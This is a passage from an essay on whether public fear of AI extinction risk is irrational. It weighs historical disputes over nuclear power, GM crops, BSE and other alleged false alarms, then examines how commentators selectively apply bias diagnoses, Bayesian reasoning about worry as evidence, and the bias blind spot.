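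It is less clear how much distrust contributes to public concern. Distrust of AI companies may cause fear of AI or result from it. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses a lot or some to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Pew's measure of concern moved in the opposite direction, from 52% in 2023 to 50% in 2025 and back to 52% in 2026. We would expect this pattern if trust affected concern, but the changes in concern are small enough to be due to chance.

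Distrust is also a poor explanation for sudden changes in concern unless trust changes suddenly too. Trust in businesses' use of AI was lower in 2023 than in 2026, and 2023 was the year of the large jump in Pew's series. To test which comes first, researchers could interview the same people several times a year about both trust and concern. If distrust causes concern, people who lose trust by one interview should tend to be more worried by the next, even if they have heard no new evidence about AI.

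## Earlier public fears called irrational: nuclear power, GM crops and others

Experts and officials accused the public of irrational fear long before AI, and some of these disputes are now old enough for us to check who was right. For each one, we can ask who made the accusation, what people feared, what later evidence showed, and whether the two sides disagreed about the probability of harm or about control, fairness and trust.

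People who call public fears of a technology irrational have often relied on what sociologists call the deficit model, the idea that people oppose a technology because they know too little about it. If the model is correct, accurate information should persuade them.

### The official estimate of reactor risk

In 1972 the American government began a study of reactor accidents under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. No commercial reactor in the country had yet released much radioactivity, so his team had no deaths on which to base an estimate. They worked out which sequences of failures could melt a reactor's fuel, how likely each sequence was and how many people the radiation would kill. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) compared the results with more familiar dangers.

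| Cause of death | One person's chance per year |
|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 1 in 4,000 |
| Air travel | 1 in 100,000 |
| Lightning | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| Accidents at 100 nuclear reactors | 1 in 5,000,000,000 |

By these figures, someone who drove a car but feared reactors had their priorities wrong, because a road accident was more than a million times as likely to kill them. The researchers themselves left society to decide whether the risk was acceptable. Their charts of major disasters counted only deaths soon after an accident, and they estimated later cancers separately.

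The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, challenged the study in *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977), and a congressman's complaints led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to appoint a review group. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method but could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. They thought the study had greatly understated the uncertainty, and that its summary made reactors look safer than the full analysis justified. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and stopped treating the overall estimate of risk as reliable (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1979). The electricity industry's research institute disagreed, arguing in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the study had probably exaggerated the danger and, at worst, had understated it by a factor of less than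 four.

Ten weeks after the Commission's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island's *Technical Staff Analysis Reports Summary* (1979) concluded that people who had read the study properly should have expected such an accident. The study's best estimates implied a 13% chance of one by then, and its upper estimates implied an 80% chance. Someone who had thought the two sets of estimates equally credible should therefore have become 86% confident in the upper ones. The staff also found that regulators had taken the study as confirming that they were doing their work well. They kept preparing for large pipe breaks, although Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks contributed more to the risk.

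People who distrusted the figure of 1 in 5 billion were therefore right to do so. But an unreliable estimate can be too high or too low, and radiation from the accident probably killed nobody.

### Nuclear fear as a phobia

Robert DuPont, a psychiatrist who ran a phobia clinic in Maryland, called fear of nuclear power "widespread, irrational" and said that more people feared nuclear plants than feared smoking, according to *Nuclear fear a phobia* (1984), a report in the New Zealand newspaper the Press. In 1984 the US Energy Department agreed to pay him $85,000 to find out whether the fear could be overcome.

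DuPont became interested when a journalist asked him to watch 13 hours of television news about nuclear power. He noticed that most of the stories were about disasters that could have happened or almost did. In Frontline's interview *Dr. Robert DuPont*, he gives four reasons for the fear of nuclear power: an accident might kill many people at once, other people control the reactors, few people are familiar with them, and few think they need them.

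Some of these reasons have nothing to do with probability. A person who thinks the country can get its electricity another way may accept the official odds and still refuse the risk, as a patient might refuse a fairly safe operation they do not need. Unfamiliarity looks more like a source of error, and DuPont recommends tours of power stations to reduce it. But he also says nuclear workers are so used to reactors that managers have to threaten them with dismissal to make them follow safety routines. If familiarity removes fear whether or not the danger is real, the calm of people who know a technology well is weak evidence that it is safe.

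To test the phobia theory, Levi and Holder, in *Nuclear Power* (1986), asked 210 students about the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. Students who cared more about the environment tended to be less willing to accept nuclear power, and those who believed experts' safety evaluations were more willing. Both findings are correlations in a student sample, so dislike of reactors may have led to distrust of experts. But doubting the experts was hardly phobic, since the regulator had disowned its own best-known estimate a few years earlier.

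*Images of nuclear energy*, by the historian Spencer Weart, partly supports both sides. It calls nuclear power the most extreme case of public fear exceeding what experience seems to justify. It also shows that the frightening images predate the technology. Physicists talked of blowing up the world soon after 1901, and in a 1936 film Boris Karloff played a scientist whom radiation turns into a murderer. Such images can make a fear vivid, but Weart thinks the leading opponents of reactors were really fighting secretive, centralised authority. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had earned a reputation for arrogance.

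It is also unclear that fear ruined the industry, as DuPont believes it did. Hansen and Tickner note in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that by late 1975, more than three years before the Three Mile Island accident, American utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished nuclear plants. Public opposition was only part of the reason, because inflation had also made construction expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than experts had predicted.

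### Deaths from reactors and deaths from fear

Later evidence supports critics of the public's fear of nuclear power on one important point, that nuclear power causes far fewer deaths than coal for the same amount of electricity. Our World in Data estimates that coal kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, and that nuclear power kills about 0.03, including the victims of Chernobyl and Fukushima. Estimates of Chernobyl's eventual death toll vary widely, and one of the higher ones is 60,000 deaths from cancer. Even that many would raise nuclear power's rate only to about 0.6, roughly one-fortieth of coal's, because the world's reactors have generated about 100,000 terawatt-hours.

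People who preferred coal to nuclear power because they thought it safer were therefore mistaken. In a 2019 working paper on Germany's decision to close its reactors, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that burning fossil fuels instead caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year. Critics of alarm need to identify this kind of substitution. The comparison with coal is a weaker argument against someone who wanted to replace both nuclear power and coal with wind power or lower consumption.

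Fear and disruption have also done harm after accidents. Japan's Ministry of the Environment's *Psychological Effects* (2013) cites international assessments that Chernobyl's psychological effects exceeded the direct health effects of radiation. It attributes the distress to several causes, including the collapse of the Soviet Union, and mentions reports that dispute the assessment. The Soviet authorities said nothing publicly about the accident for two days, which gave people reason to expect the worst.

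After the 2011 Fukushima accident, DuPont said that Americans' reaction was far out of proportion, citing Californians who were taking potassium iodide (NPR, *Fear Dominates Discussions On Nuclear Power*, 2011). These Californians were across the Pacific from the reactor and plainly misjudged the probability of harm.

The evacuation in Japan is harder to judge. According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, the government moved 154,000 people and about 1,600 died from the stress. The article quotes the view that radiation levels did not justify the evacuation and that the government "basically panicked". If so, the fatal overreaction was the government's rather than the public's. But the government had to decide before it knew how much radiation would escape.

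The bias diagnosis holds best for beliefs about physical danger, such as the belief that a power station can explode like a nuclear bomb. It does not answer people who objected to official secrecy, radioactive waste or their own lack of a say. Fear also changed with politics. In Physics World's *Nuclear fear revisited*, Weart reports that nuclear fear declined after 1986, the year of the Chernobyl accident but also the year relations between the United States and the Soviet Union began to improve. If memorable accidents were the main cause of fear, it should have grown after Chernobyl.

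### GM crops and the deficit model

The next big dispute began in 1996, when the first cargoes of genetically modified (GM) soya and maize reached Europe from the United States. By 1999, European governments had stopped approving new GM products. Many scientists thought the opposition irrational. In June 2016, more than 100 Nobel laureates signed a letter accusing Greenpeace and other opponents of "emotion and dogma".

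In *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe*, Marris, Wynne and colleagues (2001) studied both the public and the people who made claims about it. They interviewed officials, companies and campaigners, and ran 55 focus groups in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. They listed ten common beliefs about the public that the focus groups contradicted or qualified. These "myths" included the beliefs that people oppose GM crops because they are ignorant of the science, that they unreasonably demand zero risk, and that sensational news stories control their opinions.

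The participants knew little about genetic engineering, but most of their concerns did not depend on mistakes about it. They drew on everyday knowledge that bees fly from field to field, that people break well-meant rules, and that companies and regulators had mishandled earlier risks. They asked who would benefit, who had decided to develop the crops, and who would be responsible if something went wrong. They assumed that nobody could predict every effect, and they distrusted officials' denials of uncertainty.

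One of their expectations soon proved correct. In 2000, a GM maize called StarLink, which American regulators had approved only for animal feed, turned up in taco shells. Investigators did not confirm that it had made anyone ill, but the rule meant to keep it out of human food had failed.

Focus groups can reveal people's reasons but are a poor way to measure how common those reasons are. People may also give respectable reasons for a reaction that began as disgust. Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin (2016) found that 71% of American opponents of GM food wanted to prohibit it however large the benefits and however small the risks, which seems unlike the ambivalence that Marris's team describe. Philip Fernbach and colleagues (2019) found that the strongest opponents knew the least about genetics but thought they knew the most. The deficit model may therefore explain some of the strongest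 opposition, even if it does not explain most people's doubts.

On health, the later evidence supports the scientists. The US National Academies' 2016 review found no substantiated evidence that food from GM crops was less safe than other food. But it also found that herbicide-resistant weeds had become a major problem for farmers, and it found no evidence that GM crops had made American yields grow faster. The finding on yields is relevant to a question people in the focus groups had asked, which was why anyone needed the crops at all.

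People also seem to see more risk in products they consider less useful. Gaskell, in *Agricultural Biotech And Public Attitudes In The EU*, found this pattern across seven uses of biotechnology, and people viewed medicines more favourably than food. The affect heuristic predicts this pattern, but so does a reasonable suspicion that companies take less care with products whose main benefit is profit. A campaign that told Europeans only that the food was safe would not have addressed their main objections.

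### Reassurances that failed

The focus groups repeatedly brought up bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, which they saw as an example of how regulators normally behave. In 1990, after some British schools had stopped serving beef, the agriculture minister John Gummer offered his four-year-old daughter a hamburger on television. In 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably caused a new, fatal brain disease in humans.

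A public inquiry into BSE concluded in 2000 that ministers had not lied. They had believed the risk to humans was remote, and had reassured people too much because they wanted to prevent an alarmist overreaction. In effect, they had treated public fear as a bias before they knew whether it was wrong. The human form of the disease has killed 178 people in Britain, far fewer than the 136,000 deaths that epidemiologists in 2000 could not rule out. Someone who stopped eating beef in 1990 was right that officials had underestimated the danger, but may still have greatly overestimated their own chance of dying.

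Leaded petrol is a clearer failure, because the dispute was about probability and harm, and the people who feared it were right. In October 1924, five workers died and dozens fell ill after exposure to the lead additive at a New Jersey refinery, and newspapers called it "loony gas". The chemist Thomas Midgley washed his hands in the additive in front of reporters to show that it was safe. In 1926, a government committee found no grounds for a ban, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped only in 2021. By then, researchers had linked even low lead exposure to lower intelligence in children.

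Factory inspectors, rather than a frightened public, gave the early warnings about asbestos. An inspector in Britain described the harm from the dust in 1898, but the country did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999, and the material still kills about 5,000 people there a year. Manufacturers long argued that workers could use it safely. The case is good evidence against trusting an industry's assurances, but it provides little evidence about whether ordinary people judge risk well.

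### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Three failed reassurances do not show that the public is usually right, because anyone can pick out cases in which public fears proved justified. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) tried to correct for this selection bias. The agency's first volume, in 2001, had covered only cases in which governments ignored early warnings of real dangers. Its editors had invited industry to suggest false alarms but received no suitable examples.

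For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched for cases in which critics accused governments of regulating a harmless activity. They found 88. They classed a case as a false alarm only if it had led to regulation and later evidence showed with at least 67% confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. The table gives the number of each verdict in their full list.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
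|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them should not prevent precautions. Their count supports this less than it seems to, because 32 cases are uncertain. If all of those turned out to be false alarms, false alarms would outnumber real risks 36 to 28. Hansen and Tickner also acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

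Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) published an earlier version of the count in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. The main critic, Cox (2007), replied in *Regulatory False Positives* that they had labelled risks "real" without evidence of actual or potential harm, for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts and uncertain statistical associations as proven causes. Such choices can affect how a case is classified. Hansen and Tickner list Love Canal as a real risk, while Kuran and Sunstein use it as their main example of a mistaken panic.

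The definition also makes the review a poor test of public fear. Many British parents refused the MMR vaccine because they believed it caused autism, and large studies found no link. This false and harmful public alarm falls outside the definition because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine.

Conversely, the public did not start three of the four alarms that do count. In 1976 a soldier in New Jersey died of a new strain of swine flu, and leading scientists unanimously advised President Ford to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme over a possible link to a rare nerve disease, and the epidemic never came. American agriculture officials wrongly expected a crop disease to devastate the maize harvest again in 1971, and regulators acted against saccharin because it caused cancer in rats. Only food irradiation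 fits the usual picture of a fearful public, because consumers resisted it after international reviews had found it safe.

### Fears that may have prevented the harm

A warning can look false because people acted on it. Before 2000, many computers stored years as two digits, so programmers feared that machines would read "00" as 1900 and fail. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. That outcome could mean that the repairs worked or that the danger was never serious.

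There is some evidence for both conclusions. The Y2K fault was real, and at a hospital in Sheffield it led a computer to miscalculate the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. But countries that had spent much less, such as Italy, also avoided disaster. That comparison is imperfect, because those countries used software that companies elsewhere had already repaired, and some of them depended less on computers.

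The ozone case is easier to judge because scientists could measure the damage and model what would have happened without action. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals responsible. CHE (2013), a set of slides from an environmental health group, cites a United Nations estimate that the agreement avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. Critics had called the threat exaggerated, and it is among the 88 alleged false alarms. If AI companies and governments take precautions and no catastrophe follows, people will again argue about whether the threat was exaggerated, probably with less evidence to settle it.

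### Judging a record chosen in hindsight

Suppose that over a century the public feared 1,000 technologies and products, and 100 of them were dangerous. Two authors could write accurate books, one about 20 fears that proved correct and the other about 88 that did not, but readers could not learn from either book that the public was right 10% of the time. To find that figure, researchers would need a list of fears compiled before the outcomes were known, such as every hazard in a national poll from 1980. They would also need a list of dangers that the public had ignored.

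Even if few public fears proved correct, that would not prove the public irrational. If a precaution costs $1 million and would avert $100 million of harm, it is worth taking whenever the chance of harm is above 1%. A society that followed this rule could respond to dozens of false alarms for every real one and still benefit overall. The record can, however, show recurring errors of judgment. Officials have repeatedly treated a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety, and members of the public have repeatedly overlooked the dangers of the alternatives to what they feared.

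As with nuclear power in the 1970s, nobody can count deaths from the worst possible AI accident. Experts therefore have to calculate or guess its probability, and people have to decide whose figures to trust. AI also raises the questions about need, consent and responsibility that the European focus groups asked about GM crops. Critics who respond with a lower probability of extinction may be right about the probability without answering those questions.

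The engineers who built nuclear reactors mostly said they were safe, while some of the people who build AI warn that it could cause human extinction, so the old picture of calm experts and a frightened public does not simply apply to AI. The possibility of extinction also makes the feared harm different. Every past fear of human extinction has proved false, but that would be true even if some of the dangers had been serious, because nobody would have survived to record an exception.

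## Whether the diagnoses are applied selectively

British ministers tried to prevent an overreaction to mad cow disease before they knew how dangerous it was. Commentators on AI can likewise diagnose overreaction or underreaction before they know how large the risk is. Someone who already thinks extinction unlikely may look for the bias behind other people's alarm, and someone who already thinks it likely may look for the bias behind their calm. If critics choose their targets this way, a diagnosis is better evidence of the critic's opinion of AI than of the public's psychology.

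### Four explanations of calm and four of alarm

Some writers try to explain why people are calm about AI risk. The investment writer Joe Wiggins asks readers to imagine a new kind of nuclear power that is cheap and abundant but has a 10% chance of killing everyone within 50 years. He thinks most people would refuse it, yet they tolerate AI despite similar warnings. Oliver thinks some threats are so big that people act as if they were not there. *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, a page by the campaign group PauseAI, says most people first respond with ridicule, denial and disbelief. Bengio (2026), a pioneer of modern AI, explains his own former calm in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to AI researchers. He says he fell into motivated reasoning because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm.

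On the other side, Ball blames public alarm on the AI industry and a long history of stories about intelligent machines. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that talk of extinction is convenient for executives who want to avoid discussing harms their products already cause. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said AI leaders who warn of catastrophe "must be doing it for ulterior reasons". Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) looks for a common pattern behind repeated fears that technology will destroy civilisation.

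The table records how each of them treats the size of the risk, and some of the evidence they offer for the diagnosis.

| Who | Attitude explained | View of the risk itself | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiggins | Public calm | Sets the question aside | Comparison with nuclear power |
| Oliver | Public calm | Believes the experts who are worried | Behaviour of people in London |
| PauseAI | Public calm | Wants people to take it seriously and act | People's first reactions |
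| Bengio | His own former calm | Thinks AI threatens society | His memory of his own thinking |
| Ball | Public alarm | Disputes the claims of extinction | Media reactions to AI researchers |
| Lennard | Executives' warnings | Stresses existing harms | Timing of the warnings |
| Huang | Executives' warnings | "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 | The warners build AI themselves |
| Palladium | Repeated fears of technology | Wants each prediction judged separately | Number of past predictions |

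Observations like these can only suggest a cause. Wiggins comes closest to a standard that doesn't require knowing the true risk. Someone who would refuse a 10% chance of extinction from reactors but accept the same chance from AI, for similar benefits, is being inconsistent. But readers have to accept the 10% in the reactor example, while they can doubt it for AI, and Wiggins acknowledges that some people find the claims about AI preposterous. To show inconsistency, researchers would have to ask people for their own estimate of the risk from AI, then ask whether they would accept an imaginary reactor with the same risk.

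PauseAI adds that people often become afraid only after thinking about the subject for a long time. Campaigners may have this impression because people who think about it and remain unconvinced rarely join a campaign. Ball's explanation has a different problem. The industry may have spread the story, but it did not invent it. Ball himself points out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom ran an AI company, were giving these warnings years ago.

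Lennard says her point holds whatever the executives believe, so it is more about the effect of their warnings than the cause. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of such a distraction among readers in their headline experiments, but they did not test what politicians and newspapers neglect.

Bengio applies a bias diagnosis to himself, as Yudkowsky did with his own early lack of anxiety. But both were explaining opinions they had since given up, which is easier than looking for bias in an opinion one still holds.

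Eight hand-picked texts cannot show how common selectivity is. A one-sided diagnosis also does not prove that its author is unfair, because people try to explain errors where they think they see them. Someone who puts the risk at 20% will want to explain the public's calm, not its alarm. An author is unfair when they accept weaker evidence for a diagnosis because it discredits the other side. To measure that, researchers could collect a random sample of opinion articles, remove every clue to the author's view of AI, and have independent judges rate the evidence for each diagnosis.

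### The same bias for opposite conclusions

Writers can easily find a diagnosis for either side because many biases work in both directions. The table gives examples from three texts.

| Bias and source | Used to explain alarm | Used to explain calm |
|---|---|---|
| Availability, Yudkowsky | Reporters recall *Terminator* as if it were a historical case | Nobody has ever experienced an extinction |
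| Availability, Roy-Stang and Davies | Someone has just watched a film about killer robots | Nobody can recall an extinction |
| Affect heuristic, Wiggins | "Nuclear" brings bombs and meltdowns to mind | AI seems like a harmless helper |
| Clustering illusion, Roy-Stang and Davies | A chance series of mishaps looks like a trend | An imaginary trend makes AI look safe |

The clustering illusion is the tendency to see patterns in random data. Roy-Stang and Davies use it to explain both overreaction and underreaction to AI risk within a single paragraph, and they do the same with availability within a single section.

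A theory can explain opposite results and still be testable. Gravity explains both why a stone sinks and why a cork floats, and we can predict which will happen by measuring their densities beforehand. But a commentator who sees worry about AI and then picks a memory to explain it has not measured or predicted anything.

Wennerberg shows how hard it is to escape this kind of explanation, whether one warns about AI calmly or frantically. He presumes that AI safety researchers are sincere, but suggests that the public doubts them because they discuss the end of the world so calmly. He compares Hubinger's statement about extinction to a "fun little factoid" and suggests that the researchers take a hidden pleasure in imagining the apocalypse. Activists who chained themselves to OpenAI's gates seem to him more obviously sincere, but also "a little bit mad". Demeanour is poor evidence of whether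 the predictions are true.

### When the origin of a belief counts against it

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a belief just because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that a dream of a snake biting its own tail gave him the idea that benzene molecules are rings. Dreams are a bad guide to chemistry, but later experiments confirmed his idea.

Still, the origin of a belief can matter. Suppose you think it is three o'clock because a clock shows that time, and then you learn that the clock stopped last week. This removes your reason for thinking it is three without giving you a reason to think it isn't. The reasonable estimate is then whatever you would have guessed without the clock.

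The same reasoning applies to worry about AI. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and then learn that someone is worried. If that person would be equally likely to worry whether the risk was high or low, perhaps because they worry about everything, your estimate should stay at 10%, though the worry could still be correct.

Now suppose Petra is somewhat sensitive to the danger. She has an 80% chance of being worried if the risk is high and a 60% chance if it is low. By the rules of probability, her worry should raise your estimate to:

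(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.08 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 13%

A bias usually weakens such evidence without destroying it. Suppose that in a population that watches no films about AI, each person has a 50% chance of being worried if the risk is high and a 20% chance if it is low. One person's worry would then raise your estimate of the probability that the risk is high from 10% to about 22%. If films frightened half of those who would otherwise have stayed calm, the chances would become 75% and 60%, and one person's worry would raise your estimate from 10% to only about 12%. A critic who proves that films frighten people has therefore shown that we should give their worry less weight. To show that we should ignore it, the critic would have to prove that people would be just as worried if the risk were low.

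Petra may also have an argument. She might point to a test result that is four times as likely if the risk is high as if it is low. That result alone should raise your estimate from 10% to about 31%, even if Petra read about it only because she is anxious, since her anxiety didn't affect what the test found.

### A symmetry test

The same arithmetic applies to calm. With the first set of numbers, Petra has a 20% chance of being calm if the risk is high and a 40% chance if it is low. If you found her calm, your estimate of the chance that the risk is high should fall from 10% to about 5%. If she were equally likely to be worried whether the risk was high or low, the same would be true of her being calm, and neither would be evidence about the risk.

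A critic who dismisses a group's worry about AI as a product of films cannot then cite the calm of other members of that group as a sign that AI is safe. The same applies to a campaigner who dismisses people's calm as denial but treats their later worry as a sign of insight. Different groups' reactions can deserve different weight, since an engineer who tests AI systems should be more sensitive to the danger than someone who has never used one. But a critic who weighs them differently needs evidence that one group is more sensitive to the danger than the other.

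We can test explanations based on motives in a similar way, by swapping the conclusion and keeping the evidence the same. Huang suspects AI leaders of hidden motives. He says he doesn't know what those motives are, but suggests that the leaders want relief from existing laws. Hong notes that chips from Huang's own company, Nvidia, run much of the AI industry, and that demand for AI has helped make Nvidia the world's most valuable company. Anyone who rejects a warning because the speaker may profit from it should be at least as suspicious of a reassurance from Huang. Likewise, anyone who dismisses Huang because he may profit should not ignore the possibility that AI companies gain from sounding powerful.

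Motives matter most when a speaker asks to be believed without giving an argument. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% and Huang's of 0% are both testimony of this kind, so it is reasonable to ask what each man knows and what he stands to gain. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, considers Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, a good witness to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe, because he worked at the two companies for about three years in total. Marcus sees less reason to think that such people understand how the world works outside their technical field.

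One can test an explanation based on motives. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who is himself worried about AI, reasons in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that if companies warn of extinction for profit, experts without a stake in those companies should be less worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. He adds that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence against a simple profit motive, but it does not prove that the warnings are correct, because academics and executives may have read the same books and made the same mistake.

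### The bias blind spot

Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross (2002) asked students and airport travellers how prone they were to various biases, such as taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances. On average, people thought they were less prone than others. This well-documented tendency, which Pronin's team called the bias blind spot, makes it harder for people to examine themselves for bias.

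Some Stanford students claimed to be less biased than the average American, and they may be right. But students also rated themselves as less biased than their classmates, which cannot be true of the group as a whole. In another study, people who had rated themselves as better than average at various things were then given a text saying that most people show this bias. Only about a quarter conceded that their own ratings had been too flattering.

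The effect has replicated well. Subramanya Prasad Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) repeated two of the original studies with 969 participants and again found a large gap between how biased people thought they were and how biased they thought others were. The gap was smaller for faults that are easier to notice in oneself, such as procrastination. Irene Scopelliti and colleagues (2015) found that only one of 661 adults said they were more biased than the average person.

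Pronin's explanation is that people judge others by their behaviour and themselves by their thoughts. They search their own minds for signs of bias, find none because biases mostly work outside awareness, and conclude that they are being objective. The anchoring experiments that Yudkowsky reviews support this, because participants influenced by an irrelevant number typically denied that it had affected them.

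Intelligence does not seem to reduce the bias blind spot. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich (2012) found that students with higher cognitive ability had, if anything, slightly larger blind spots. Students who thought themselves less biased than others were no better at avoiding the biases in question. These experiments did not concern AI, but researchers could easily run a similar one by asking people on each side of the debate how much films, money, fear and friends had influenced their own opinions and those of their opponents.

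### Harsher scrutiny of unwelcome evidence

People can keep a biased opinion because they don't notice their bias, and can strengthen it by scrutinising opposing evidence more closely. In an experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979) recruited 48 students, half in favour of the death penalty and half against it. Each student read about two invented studies, one suggesting that executions deter murder and the other that they do not. The students found more faults in the study that contradicted their opinion, and afterwards said that their opinions had become more extreme.

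Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) found the same habit in a medical setting. They gave students a paper strip that supposedly tested saliva for an enzyme deficiency. Students who got bad news waited longer before accepting the result and repeated the test more often. They had no prior opinion about the enzyme to defend, so consistency with earlier beliefs doesn't fully explain the habit.

Yudkowsky gives most attention to work by the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, who showed students arguments about gun control and affirmative action. The students spent more time and effort attacking arguments they disagreed with, and when they could choose what to read, they chose sources on their own side. These effects were stronger in students who had strong opinions or knew more about politics.

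Yudkowsky then warns that his own chapter could harm readers by giving them another accusation to use against unwelcome evidence. Someone who has learned about confirmation bias, for example, might dismiss Taber and Lodge's research on it by saying that they merely found what they expected to find. Knowledge of human error is "dangerous knowledge" if people remember only the errors of those who disagree with them. People can misuse even an accurate list of biases by checking only one side's arguments against it.

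Later research supports part of this warning. Ditto and colleagues (2019) combined 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants and found that people judged the same information more favourably when it suited their politics. American liberals and conservatives were biased to almost the same degree. Some of this bias may be reasonable given their earlier beliefs, as in the example of Ana and Bill.

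The evidence that uneven scrutiny drives people further apart is much weaker. When Arthur Miller and colleagues (1993) repeated the death penalty experiment, students again said that their opinions had become more extreme, but direct measurements of their opinions before and after showed little sign of this. In three large experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock (2020) found that people on both sides tended to move towards the evidence they read. The failed replications on numeracy and politics described earlier also cast doubt on the claim that knowledgeable people are the most biased.

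Learning about bias can also reduce it. Carey Morewedge and colleagues (2015) gave people a single training session, either a video or a computer game, about several biases, including the blind spot. Participants made fewer of these errors afterwards, and some of the improvement lasted at least two months. The training included examples, and the game also gave participants feedback on their own mistakes. Readers of an opinion article that lists biases usually see only examples of other people's mistakes.

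### Answering the argument first

C. S. Lewis coined the term "Bulverism" for the habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining how they became so silly. He thought a critic should first show that the opponent is wrong. On this view, a bias diagnosis is fair once the critic has separately answered the opposing arguments, because the critic has then given reasons to think there is an error to explain.

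Marcus partly follows this order. He asks how a superintelligent machine with hostile motives would kill every human, and says he has never seen a sophisticated answer from the people who predict this. He also defends Coxon against personal attacks, including a claim, made without real evidence, that Coxon was a political operative. But he accuses "Doomers" in general of seeking publicity and making AI companies richer. That accusation may be right, but it doesn't support his view that extinction is unlikely.

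A dispute between the psychologist Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander shows what this rule can and cannot achieve. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) quotes Alexander's complaint that Pinker had spread personal explanations for fear of AI, such as that the people who worry are male, paranoid or unconventional in how they live. Pinker replied that he had never called Alexander names, and that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. He still called most AI doom scenarios preposterous.

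Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, promised to answer Pinker's arguments first and question his honour afterwards. Pinker had argued, for instance, that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow until a machine knows everything. Alexander replied that he needs only a much weaker premise, that each generation of AI models is more capable than the last and that one will eventually surpass humans. He then suggested that Pinker was being stubborn, citing statements from 2019, 2022 and 2023 in which, he says, Pinker doubted that AI would improve much.

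That is a bias diagnosis too, but readers can check it against Pinker's past predictions. A run of mistaken forecasts about AI's abilities is a good reason to distrust the next such forecast, but a weaker reason to distrust Pinker's doubts about extinction, since a very capable machine might still be harmless.

Pinker and Alexander still disagree. In his reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction from AI between one in five and one in three. Each has answered the other at length, so each could now feel entitled to explain why the other refuses to see reason. The rule depends on someone judging that an argument has been answered, and people tend to find their own answers convincing. Critics could guard against this by stating beforehand what evidence would change their minds, or by asking their opponents whether they have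 described the opposing argument correctly.
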